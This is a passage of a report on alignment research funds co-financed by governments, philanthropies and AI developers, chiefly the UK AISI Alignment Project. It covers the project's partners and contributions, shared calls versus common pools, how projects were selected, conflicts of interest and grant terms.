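# Alignment research funds paid for jointly by governments, philanthropies and AI developers

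## What a co-financed alignment research fund is

A co-financed alignment research fund pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under human control, using money, computing power or other support from companies together with governments, philanthropies or both. The main example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched in July 2025. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among its first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. These companies have a stake in what the researchers find, as companies did in earlier arrangements of this kind. Carmakers have shared the cost of air pollution research with the US government, and other industries have paid into medical research alongside public agencies.

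### Alignment research and the developers' resources

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Its *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions.

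In a fairly representative project from the first round, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside an AI model step by step during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, to follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford team wants to find out whether that predictability would let a developer steer training towards solutions that behave as intended and away from simpler ones that do not. Mathematics can answer part of this question, but testing the idea on models that resemble commercial ones means training such models, which takes far more computing than a proof does.

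Developers hold most of what that kind of test requires. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) that independent researchers often struggle to pursue work that depends on large amounts of computing and on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes access as varying along three dimensions: access to the model itself, information about it, and time to examine it. Someone who wants to know whether a model conceals its aims may need to inspect its internal workings, which a public chat window doesn't allow.

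Not all applicants depend heavily on a company's computing, though. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, won an award to apply the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, which should need little hardware. OpenAI itself concedes that developers have no advantage in many kinds of useful research. A fund that offers a lot of computing will therefore be more useful to applicants who need it than to those who hardly do.

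### Two ways of combining the money

Funders who act together can merge their money or only coordinate it. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, guidance from a European support service for joint research programmes, sets out how a common pool works: a central unit holds all the contributions, and the funders accept whatever a joint body decides. IVAR's *Not just another grant* (2026) describes the same structure on a small scale in Edinburgh, where public and charitable funders pay into one fund against poverty, racism and climate change. Citizens decide on the awards, and an oversight body checks that the decisions are lawful and fit the fund's purpose but does not override them.

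In a shared call, several funders use one application process, but each may choose and pay for its own projects. The terms funders use don't reliably show which arrangement they have. The Belmont Forum, an international group of research funders, refers to a "common pool of resources", but in a team from the United States, South Africa and Japan, each member gets money from their own country's funder.

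For example, a government, a charity and an AI developer might each put £2 million into a fund. Ten research teams apply for £1 million each, and an expert panel ranks their proposals. On its own, the government would pay only for tests of AI in public services, the charity only for mathematical theory, and the developer only for experiments on large models.

| Panel's rank | Subject | Common pool | Shared call |
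|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory | Award | Award from the charity |
| 2 | Theory | Award | Award from the charity |
| 3 | Theory | Award | None |
| 4 | Large models | Award | Award from the developer |
| 5 | Public services | Award | Award from the government |
| 6 | Theory | Award | None |
| 7 | Large models | None | Award from the developer |
| 8 | Public services | None | Award from the government |
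| 9 | Theory | None | None |
| 10 | Large models | None | None |

The funders spend £6 million on six projects either way. Under the shared call, applications 3 and 6 go unfunded because the charity has spent its budget, and 7 and 8 replace them. The average rank of the winners worsens from 3.5 to 4.5. Theory projects receive two awards instead of four, and experiments on large models, the developer's preferred subject, receive two instead of one.

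In that version, every funder must still follow the panel's ranking, but some shared calls are looser. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, and UK AISI's *How to apply* adds that funders other than the UK government may set different terms. On paper, this makes the Alignment Project a shared call. If the invented developer had the same freedom and its staff liked application 10, it could fund that application even though the panel ranked it last.

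A common pool moves the problem of company preferences to the body that decides the awards. A developer with a vote on that body has a say in all six awards instead of two.

European governments have long experience of both designs. *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) reports that about 80 percent of Europe's joint research programmes use a shared call with one central ranking, known there as a virtual common pot. The reasons are political, since no government likes to see its contribution go to other countries' researchers, and each is tempted to cut its own spending and rely on its partners. The shared call somewhat lowers the quality of the projects funded. Hünermund and Dirk Czarnitzki studied Eurostars, a programme of 33 countries for small and medium-sized firms that do research. They compared firms next to each other in the ranking,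 where one got a grant and the other didn't because its country's budget had run out. Better-ranked projects created more jobs per grant, and the shared call made each job that the grants created 27 percent more expensive than a common pool would have.

The 27 percent figure comes from Eurostars and measures jobs, not research findings. A similar loss would occur in alignment research only if reviewers can tell in advance which projects will succeed. OpenAI says "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". Where that is true, having funders with different preferences may justify funding projects that reviewers rank lower on average.

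Funders can also pool part of the money for the top of the ranking and keep the rest under their own control. Hünermund and Czarnitzki's simulation suggests that pooling a quarter of the Eurostars budget would have avoided much of the extra cost. In the invented case, if each funder pools £1 million and keeps £1 million, the pool pays for applications 1, 2 and 3, the developer funds 4, the government 5 and the charity 6, which is the same result as the common pool. ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* recommends a similar arrangement, in which European Union money tops up the funders whose budgets run out first.

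### What counts as a contribution

Cash is the simplest form. A grant pays for salaries, equipment and travel, and the recipient can buy from anyone.

Computing credits entitle a researcher to a set amount of a company's services. Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's July 2025 press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund's later web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, also lists credits for using AI models over the internet. It is hard to tell from outside what credits cost the giver. Lending spare chips costs a company little, but lending scarce ones means giving up other uses for them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety research as competing with customers and the training of stronger models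 for the same hardware. The model's starting shares of a developer's computing, which are assumed rather than measured, are 5 percent for safety, 50 percent for research on stronger models and 45 percent for customers.

This matters when a total combines different forms of contribution. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million of "government funding and company commitments" for a UK laboratory outside the alignment field. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government is providing £100 million, while the companies are providing up to £200 million, or up to two thirds of the total, in credits and model access rather than money.

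Credits can also go unused after a company awards them. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, six of them run by developers. Six of the ten did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda then followed one award, her own 25-seat workspace at a US university that required a review even of free tools. Eighteen days after her request, she had received only an automated ticket. This single case shows only that such delays can happen. Lavinda also used AI to help code the documents, and agreement was weak on the more interpretive items. Still, the face value of credits is at best an upper limit on what researchers get out of them.

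Unlike a grant, an investment gives the funder something back. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that non-profits and universities typically receive grants, while for-profit companies may receive venture capital in return for shares. An investor who owns part of a start-up has reason to protect its commercial secrets, and AISI warned that projects with venture capital might face extra limits on publishing.

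Funding totals seldom include staff time. AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, one of its own researchers, who advises on the proposal's scope, methods and budget before submission. Of all the forms of contribution, this advice probably has the most direct effect on the content of the research, and here it comes from a government body rather than a company.

### What the parties say they want

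UK ministers give two reasons for the Alignment Project, safety and growth, and link them through trust. In the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". At the 2025 launch, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of his country's economic future and of AI systems that are reliable as well as powerful. Public research agencies had narrower aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for instance, looked for mathematically rigorous assurances to complement a programme it already ran.

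Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, wanted to speed up leading alignment researchers and to draw in people from other fields.

Among the companies, Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke of a better understanding of how AI systems work, and Amazon Web Services spoke of innovation "with trust at the forefront". OpenAI gave the fullest account, arguing that today's dominant methods may fail to scale and that, if they do fail, the field will need outside teams whose ideas do not follow any developer's plans. This argument is sound but limited, and it would justify a gift with no conditions. But ministers and companies also want the public to have confidence in AI, and a researcher who finds that a system is unsafe serves that interest only indirectly.

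Applicants' questions best show what researchers want. In the clarification document, they asked whether funders would have to approve publications, who would own the results, and how a university could hire anyone if projects had to start two weeks after the award. Scientists on the fund's advisory board described broader aims in statements that UK AISI published. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, spoke of provable guarantees, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, spoke of learning how severe the risks are.

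All of these are prepared statements, most from press releases. They show what each party was willing to say in public, but not whether it had other motives.

### Five questions and two effects

A fund's arrangements are the best basis for comparing it with others, since stated aims are of little help. Five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Who paid what? The answer has to keep cash apart from credits, shares and staff time, and pledges apart from payments.
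2. Who set the topics? A funder that writes the list of eligible subjects can shape the research without ever seeing an application.
3. Who chose the projects? This includes whether a separation rule kept those who paid out of the decision.
4. What terms did recipients accept? Grant terms cover payment, reporting, publication and ownership of results, and a right to delay publication can matter more than a vote on awards.
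5. Did the fund last? Researchers who hope for a second grant have a reason to keep the funders content, and a company that can leave at any time has leverage even if it never uses it.

The answers bear on two effects that people often confuse, extra money and influence. Extra money from any donor pays for extra projects. Influence is a change, caused by the company's contribution, in which questions, researchers or findings a fund supports or publishes. Comparing the company with a donor who gives the same sum and has no stake separates the two effects. In the invented shared call, such a donor would have paid for applications 3 and 4, the two best still without an award. The developer paid for 4 and 7, so its influence is the replacement of 3 by 7. OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project did not affect the selection process and only raised the number of vetted projects that could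 receive money. If so, the grant worked like the developer's £2 million in the common pool, which extended the list of awards from four to six in the panel's own order. Influence can be unintentional. Free credits for one company's models can lead researchers to study those models rather than a rival's, even if nobody at the company asked for it. Influence is also not always harmful, since a developer may know of a real problem that outsiders have missed.

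Legitimacy is the public or official trust that a company gains from taking part, whether or not its conduct has changed. When the UK's deputy prime minister called the support of OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable", he gave them official praise, which may or may not have increased anyone's trust in them. A company can gain legitimacy without influencing the fund, and a strict separation rule may even help, because the company can point to the rule as proof of good faith. Evidence of influence would come from records of what the fund supported and turned down, while evidence of legitimacy would be signs that officials or the public treated the company differently after it joined.

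## Who pays for the UK's Alignment Project

UK AISI leads the Alignment Project and has fifteen partners in the fund, four of them large technology companies. The companies' possible influence on the project depends partly on how much they paid, but the partners have published only some of the amounts. The public figures are for Canada's contribution, Amazon Web Services' computing credits and OpenAI's grant, which together make up at most about two fifths of the fund's £27 million headline total.

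### From £15 million to £27 million

The UK government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and "over £15 million", which the Government of Canada (2025) put at £15.9 million, or C$29 million. Two partners were Canadian, the national AI Safety Institute and the research charity CIFAR, and two were British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined from industry, and the other three were Halcyon Futures, Schmidt Sciences and the Safe AI Fund. The UK government invited others to join by offering research grants, cloud computing or venture funding, so an organisation could become a partner without paying cash into the fund.

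The new fund, worth about $20 million, was large for the field at the time. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also its main funder.) ARIA was already running its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, whose funding is separate from the Alignment Project's.

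Six more partners joined in February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. UK AISI announced £12 million in additional funding and a new total of £27 million. If Canada's £15.9 million is exact, the total is closer to £27.9 million, which would explain the "over £27 million" on the fund's website.

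The UK government said in February that the £27 million would "be made available". On 5 March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament of a consortium "distributing up to £27m" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By August, UK AISI said on the fund's home page that the first round had awarded over £27 million. An award is a promise to pay over the life of a project, so none of these statements shows how much researchers have received.

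The £27 million fund worked partly as a shared call for proposals, rather than a single pot open to every applicant. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, wrote for CIFAR that Canada's contribution of up to C$1 million was specifically for Canadian research, so applicants in other countries could not receive it, however highly reviewers rated their proposals. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four projects at Canadian universities each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, and extending all four projects would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to extend only some of them or find more money.

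### What each partner gave

The table sorts the partners by type. "None" means that the fund's announcements and web pages contain no amount for that partner.

| Partner | Joined | Published amount | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments and public bodies** | | | |
| UK AISI | July 2025 | None | Grants, staff time |
| UKRI | July 2025 | None | Not stated |
| ARIA | July 2025 | None | Not stated |
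| Canada's AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to C$1m (about £0.55m) | Grants to Canadian projects |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | None | Not stated |
| **Technology companies** | | | |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5m | Cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | None | Computing resources, according to press reports |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6m ($7.5m) | Grant |
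| Microsoft | February 2026 | None | "Funding" and "support" |
| **Philanthropic funders** | | | |
| Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | None | Not stated |
| Halcyon Futures | July 2025 | None | Not stated |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | None | Not stated |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | None | Helps administer OpenAI's grant |
| **Investors** | | | |
| Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | None | Probably venture capital |
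| Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | None | Probably venture capital |

The biggest omission from the announcements is the UK government's share of the funding, which may be most of the money. Some public partners may not have contributed cash at all. At the launch, Charlotte Deane, who heads the part of UKRI that funds engineering and physical sciences, spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with UK AISI and did not mention a sum.

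Anthropic's contribution is almost as unclear. The UK government credited only Amazon Web Services with computing in its launch announcement, but Transformer and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* both reported dedicated computing resources from Anthropic as well. Anthropic's support was therefore probably at least partly in kind. UK AISI's website now also offers credits for using AI models without naming the supplier, which could be Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft. On this evidence, Anthropic's support might have been worth anywhere from a few hundred thousand pounds to several million.

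Microsoft contributed at most about £6.4 million. That is what remains of the £12 million added in February after subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million, and the UK government attributes it to "Microsoft and others". It also has to cover Australia and the other new partners, and perhaps larger contributions from old ones, so Microsoft could have given most of it or very little. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes "millions" to the two companies together, but OpenAI's grant alone would justify that word.

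It is hard to tell which of the private funders are donors and which are investors. UK AISI lists venture capital among its types of backer but doesn't say which partners it means. Sympatico Ventures is an obvious candidate. Another is the Safe AI Fund, which is run by a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*. A second forum post, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, put the investments on offer at between $100,000 and $1–2 million per start-up. It also named Google DeepMind as a collaborator, but no official list of partners includes the company. One of Google DeepMind's researchers, Sydney Levine, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which may explain the mistake.

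### How much of the total came from companies

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21 percent of £27 million. The companies' combined share depends on whether the £27 million includes Amazon Web Services' credits, worth up to £5 million.

If the £27 million headline figure includes the credits, the two published company contributions total £10.6 million, or 39 percent of it. If the credits are extra, the companies' known share of the headline figure is OpenAI's 21 percent. Adding the credits to both the company contributions and the total gives £10.6 million out of £32 million, or 33 percent of all the support on offer. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which Microsoft alone gave the £6.4 million that OpenAI did not.

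| How to count the credits | July 2025 | February 2026, published amounts | February 2026, if Microsoft gave £6.4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the total, and left out | 0% | 21% | 44% |
| Outside the total, and added to it | 25% | 33% | 53% |
| Inside the total | 33% | 39% | 63% |

All of these percentages exclude Anthropic and count the credits at full face value. Where the published amounts are right, including Anthropic would raise the percentages somewhat.

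None of the official documents settles whether the total includes the credits. The Government of Canada's announcement suggests that it does, because it describes the £15.9 million as an investment from a coalition that includes Amazon Web Services, and credits are the only thing that company is known to have given. However, the announcement's list of investors is not exact, as it leaves out Anthropic and UKRI. UK AISI's February announcement is weaker evidence that the credits are included. It says that the £27 million supports "people, time, compute and collaboration", but a cash grant can pay for computing too.

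The evidence that the credits were extra is a little better. Davidson, writing for a partner six days after the launch, gave the fund's total as over £15 million and listed the credits as "in addition". In the official grant listing, UK AISI called the project a "£15 million global fund" and offered funding and computing as separate benefits. Narayan's phrase about distributing £27 million for research projects also fits money more naturally than credits. The credits were probably extra, which would put the companies' known share at 21 percent of the headline total and about a third of everything on offer. UK AISI could settle the question by publishing a breakdown by partner and type of support, without revealing anything about individual projects.

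It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes venture capital. The UK government listed private investment as a third form of support at the launch but gave no amount. If the total does include investments, the funders hope to get that part of the money back.

At the launch in July 2025, City AM wrote of a "heavy reliance on corporate partners", but the published amounts did not really support that. Companies had pledged no known cash, and the credits made up between a quarter and a third of the total. The description became more accurate in February 2026, when OpenAI provided 47 percent of the £12 million added and Microsoft provided an unknown part of the rest. Subtracting Canada's and OpenAI's contributions from the £27 million total leaves about £21 million, or about £16 million if the total includes the credits. Public bodies, philanthropies, investors, Anthropic and Microsoft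 provided that money in unknown proportions.

### How OpenAI's grant reaches researchers

OpenAI is the only company to have published an exact amount, and it gave the fullest account of how its money would be spent. In February 2026, it announced a $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project and said that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, was "supporting the grant's administration". Business Today, an Indian magazine, went slightly further, reporting that Renaissance Philanthropy was administering the grant and that UK AISI would oversee the programme through its existing grantmaking process.

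UK AISI therefore runs the call and the expert review, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps handle the money OpenAI adds. An intermediary would normally hold the funds, sign agreements with recipients and pay them. OpenAI did not specify which of these jobs Renaissance Philanthropy does, or whether researchers sign their agreements with it or with the UK government. This matters to researchers because whoever issues the agreement usually sets the reporting duties and can stop payment. Renaissance Philanthropy joined the coalition on the same day as OpenAI, so it may be listed as a partner because of this administrative work and not because it donated money itself.

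OpenAI also said that its money did not create a new programme or selection process or influence the existing one, and that it only increased the number of vetted projects the current round could fund. The dates support the claim that OpenAI created no new process. UK AISI published its research priorities and opened applications in July 2025, almost seven months before OpenAI announced its grant. Applications closed on 10 September, and UK AISI planned to make funding decisions in November. OpenAI could have affected the topics only if it had been involved long before it became a partner.

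The claim that OpenAI had no influence on the existing process is harder to verify. The awards became public at the same time as the grant, and neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has said when the company committed its money. If it did so after reviewers had ranked the proposals, the grant could only have extended the list of winners. If it did so earlier, OpenAI could in principle have scored applications, as the fund's guidance allows each funder to do. OpenAI's statement implies that it did not, but the announcement contains no rule that would have prevented this, and neither the UK government nor UK AISI repeated the assurance in its own announcement. Transformer also noted that Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, was on the fund's advisory board from the start. This does not show that he helped choose projects, since the advisers' stated role was to guide the fund's direction.

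The timing makes OpenAI's account plausible, at least for this round. Sixty projects sharing £27 million would receive £450,000 each on average, so OpenAI's £5.6 million grant would cover about twelve of them. OpenAI's announcement does not say which projects these were, or whether anyone matched its money to particular projects. If Renaissance Philanthropy pays some recipients directly, a list of them must exist. Comparing the projects on that list with the rest would be the simplest way to test whether OpenAI's money went to a different kind of research.

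### Changes later in 2026

No partner appears to have joined or left after February 2026. UK AISI named the same organisations on the fund's backers page in June as it had in February, and again on the home page in August. Neither page lists amounts for individual partners, so a partner could have given more or stopped giving without the list changing. The fund held no second round in 2026 for which partners might have pledged new money.

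Companies made new commitments to AI safety and security in the UK that autumn, but for other purposes. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that on 14 October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing resources worth $50 million a year for five years to test the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The article links the resources to research at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London, and does not mention the Alignment Project.

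The AI Biosecurity Lab followed ten days later, with support from two of the Alignment Project's partners. Stan reports that OpenAI will give the laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, while Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. The face value of OpenAI's credits is about eighteen times its grant to the Alignment Project, though credits are less flexible than a grant.

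The UK government announced the laboratory as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for UK AISI. If UK AISI spent any of the £120 million on outside alignment research, the public share of such funding would rise, but Stan's report does not cover how UK AISI will spend it.

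## How the Alignment Project chose its projects and what terms it set

UK AISI's researchers made most of the decisions in the Alignment Project's first round. They drew up the research topics with some outside help, and they turned down about 700 of roughly 800 applications before an independent panel saw any. The companies could formally influence the choice of projects only by scoring applications against their own criteria, a right that every funder had. The fund's public documents do not record which funders used this right.

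### From over 800 applications to 60 awards

To illustrate the stages, suppose a cryptographer at a British university works on methods that let a weak computer check the answers of a much stronger one. She wants to know whether similar methods would let people check the work of an AI system more capable than they are. She has never applied for AI funding.

Under UK AISI's application guidance, applicants had six weeks to apply, until 10 September 2025. They first completed an eligibility statement on the government's funding portal, confirming what kind of organisation they worked for and that they had authority to apply on its behalf. They also agreed to give UK AISI and the other funders whatever was needed for background checks, and gave "AISI and partners" permission to process the data in their forms. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most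 doctoral students could join a team but not lead one.

The applicant then submitted an expression of interest. Its problem statement, of at most 500 words, had to explain the problem, its relevance to the fund's research priorities, her approach and what was new. She had up to 500 more words for her timetable and outputs and 200 for her budget, and she could list five earlier publications or other results. The short form suits newcomers because they can find out whether the fund is interested without spending weeks on a full proposal.

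UK AISI first checked the host organisation's registration and finances. Its research sponsors then judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. According to UK AISI's clarification document, an application had to meet all five criteria. The cryptographer would probably struggle with actionability, since a theorem about idealised computers has no immediate user. Applicants had to describe who would use their results and to consider "industry or regulatory needs". The assessment therefore took some account of developers' needs, whether or not any developer had paid into the fund.

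UK AISI planned to announce the results of this stage on 17 September, five working days after the deadline, which left the sponsors little time to read the applications. Each form allowed up to 1,200 words, so the 800 applications could have totalled nearly a million. The sponsors may have gained time by reading early applications as they arrived or by announcing the results late. UK AISI did not specify how many people would read each form, so a proposal from an unfamiliar field may have depended on one reader seeing its point.

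UK AISI published the numbers when it announced the awards in February 2026. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| Stage | Applications considered | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Over 800 | 101 | About 13% |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Whole round | Over 800 | 60 | About 7.5% |

At least 94 percent of the rejections came at the first stage, where UK AISI's staff judged short forms. UK AISI gave those applicants no individual feedback, so they could not learn which criterion they had failed.

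The 101 shortlisted applicants each worked with a research sponsor for about four weeks. UK AISI said this work refined each proposal's budget, plan and theory of change, an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. For example, the cryptographer's sponsor might have suggested adding a small experiment on a real model, and might have cut her budget to fit. The sponsor also did a final check before she submitted the full application on 15 October.

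Sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, because UK AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency of someone who has helped write a proposal to want it to win. The rule does not make the panel independent of UK AISI, because a sponsor's colleague could sit on it. The panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel made the final decisions. In February UK AISI described the two bodies as "expert reviewers and a moderation board". It did not name the members of either.

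The fund grew from £15 million when the call opened to £27 million when the awards were announced. At the average award of £450,000, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, a third of the shortlist. The other 27 awards probably depended on money that partners added after the call opened. UK AISI published no ranking or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether those 27 projects scored lower than the first 33, or by how much.

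### The funders' right to score applications

Under the application guidance, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and final funding decisions are based on the reviews. In the clarification document, UK AISI told applicants, more narrowly, that "certain funders" might apply additional scoring methods.

The rule could work in two ways. If the funders' scores go to the selection board, a company's opinion can affect any of the 101 full applications, including those paid for with public money. If each funder uses its scores only to decide how to spend its own money, a company's opinion affects only its own share of the fund.

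Canada's contribution suggests that at least one partner worked in the second way. Brooks describes the four Canadian projects as funded under CIFAR's own research programme, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, describes two of them the same way in *Amii researchers awarded AI Alignment Project research grants for safer, trustworthy AI*. CIFAR therefore paid for particular projects. It may have taken the four Canadian proposals that the panel liked best, or applied its own criteria. The only condition it has published is that the research should be Canadian.

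There are good reasons for such a rule unrelated to AI developers. CIFAR could not have spent its money as promised if a panel had awarded it to a project in Brazil. A venture capital investor has to judge whether a start-up can make money, which none of the five criteria covers. Amazon Web Services might reasonably want to check that a project can use the computing it asks for. UK AISI could have met all these needs with a narrower rule, for instance one that let companies check technical requirements but not rate the research, but it gave every funder the same right.

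OpenAI's statement that its grant did not influence the selection process is consistent with the rule, but it covers only OpenAI. The application documents contain no similar assurance about Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, which were already partners when the panel was due to meet.

OpenAI's grant could cover about twelve projects. Even if OpenAI had ignored the panel and chosen all of them by its own criteria, the other 48 awards would have been the same, so its choices could have altered at most roughly a fifth of the portfolio. This limit does not apply if companies' scores went to the selection board. UK AISI could remove most of the doubt by publishing who paid for each award and which funders scored it.

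### Who saw the applications

A separate concern for applicants is that a developer could benefit from reading the applications even if it never scored any. A developer that read every application would have seen more than 800 research ideas, most of them probably unpublished, and the names of the people behind them. That would be useful to a company that does its own alignment research and hires from the same field.

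Applicants ticked a box allowing "AISI and partners" to process their data in compliance with data protection law. That law protects personal information, such as names and career histories, but offers little protection for research ideas. The application guidance does not promise that funders would keep ideas confidential, or explain whether "partners" includes organisations that joined later. OpenAI and Microsoft were not yet listed as partners when applicants gave this permission.

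UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), written for an earlier grant programme, has separate entries on how the institute would use applicants' data and how long it would keep the data. The Alignment Project's clarification document has neither. UK AISI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which appears on the fund's website, covers visitors to the site and dates from eight months before the fund opened. The funding portal may have had its own privacy notice, and UK AISI may have sent partners only shortlisted proposals, only summaries, or nothing. No company is known to have seen an application. OpenAI wrote of "a large pool of proposals that have undergone expert review", but it could have learned that from a conversation with UK AISI.

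### Who wrote the research priorities

Applicants had to choose an area from the list of research priorities and explain how their project fitted. UK AISI's alignment team was responsible for the list, and Benjamin Hilton, who leads the team, published it in August 2025 as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field discuss their work.

*Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the topics on stopping AI systems from carrying out harmful actions they attempt. One of its five authors signs as "Buck", almost certainly Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research and one of the fund's advisers. Outsiders therefore had some part in writing the list of research topics, but Redwood is not one of the fund's backers.

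In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the introduction to the series, UK AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. On the fund's website, it said that some subjects had more detail than others mostly because "we or our collaborators" had worked on them, and that applicants should not take this as a sign of importance. Applicants in the more detailed areas still had an advantage, since they could see exactly which problems interested the sponsors.

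The same web page directed applicants who wanted more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Of the three, only Anthropic backed the fund, so the page probably linked to its list because of its standing in the field and not its contribution. The developers had helped define what counts as alignment research through their own publications before they paid into the fund. The page would probably have linked to much the same lists if donors with no stake had replaced every company in the coalition.

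Applicants could also propose work outside the list. UK AISI told them it had no preference between theory and experiment and would accept non-technical projects that met the criteria. It has not published how many of the 60 awards went to projects outside the listed areas.

### The expert advisers and conflicts of interest

The fund's website lists seven expert advisers who will "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Besides Shlegeris, they are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Zico Kolter, the cognitive scientist Marcelo Mattar, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, whose entry is still marked "TBC". None of the fund's documents gives the advisers a role in scoring applications or approving awards, but UK AISI mentioned them on its application page as a possible source of expert support for successful applicants.

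Two advisers have ties relevant to the first round. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, although the list of advisers on UK AISI's website gives only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI was not yet a partner when he became an adviser. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. When UK AISI announced the grant, it mentioned that he was LawZero's founder but not that he was also an adviser.

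There is no evidence that either man took part in decisions that affected OpenAI or LawZero. Ties like these are hard to avoid in a small field. Shlegeris also runs a research organisation, and a fund that refused to support any organisation connected with its advisers would have to turn away good applicants or do without good advisers. Usually, the adviser declares the connection and stays out of the decision.

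UK AISI published one sentence for applicants about conflicts of interest, saying that they "will be considered from this stage onwards to ensure fair assessment." The stage is the sponsors' review of the expressions of interest. UK AISI did not define a conflict or explain who had to declare one, and it is unclear whether the sentence applies to the advisers and funders as well as the reviewers. UK AISI may have had detailed internal rules. The Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research body funded jointly by the US government and carmakers, has a rule that keeps its sponsors out of the choice of studies, and the Alignment Project has published nothing comparable.

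The government's standard grant agreement requires recipients to have and maintain procedures to manage "any actual or perceived bias or conflicts of interest". This is a more explicit duty than the people who chose them face.

### What the grant terms let a funder do

That agreement comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and applies only to projects the department funds. UK AISI's application page links only to this agreement, so the conditions that come with a company's money are unknown.

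Another partner's agreement could differ considerably. For example, the research agency ARIA's standard grant agreement (2024) has a schedule that sets royalties, the percentage of income a recipient passes back to the funder. The department's agreement has no such schedule. ARIA may not have used its standard agreement for the Alignment Project.

A project's length also depended partly on who funded it. UK AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for projects across the coalition. Neither limit was strict, but a researcher who needed two years had more reason to seek funding from a partner, and so to accept that partner's terms.

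#### Payment and control of the work

The department pays monthly, after the recipient has spent the money and reported on its progress. If the cryptographer wins £300,000 for six months, or £50,000 a month, her university pays the first month's costs and has until the tenth working day of the second month to claim them back. The department has 30 days to pay after it approves the claim. The money arrives around the middle of the third month, when the university has already spent roughly £120,000. A large university can manage this, but a small non-profit might not. UK AISI offered a single advance payment, and only in exceptional circumstances. The funding does cover all eligible costs under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, including overheads of 20 percent of labour costs with no further paperwork.

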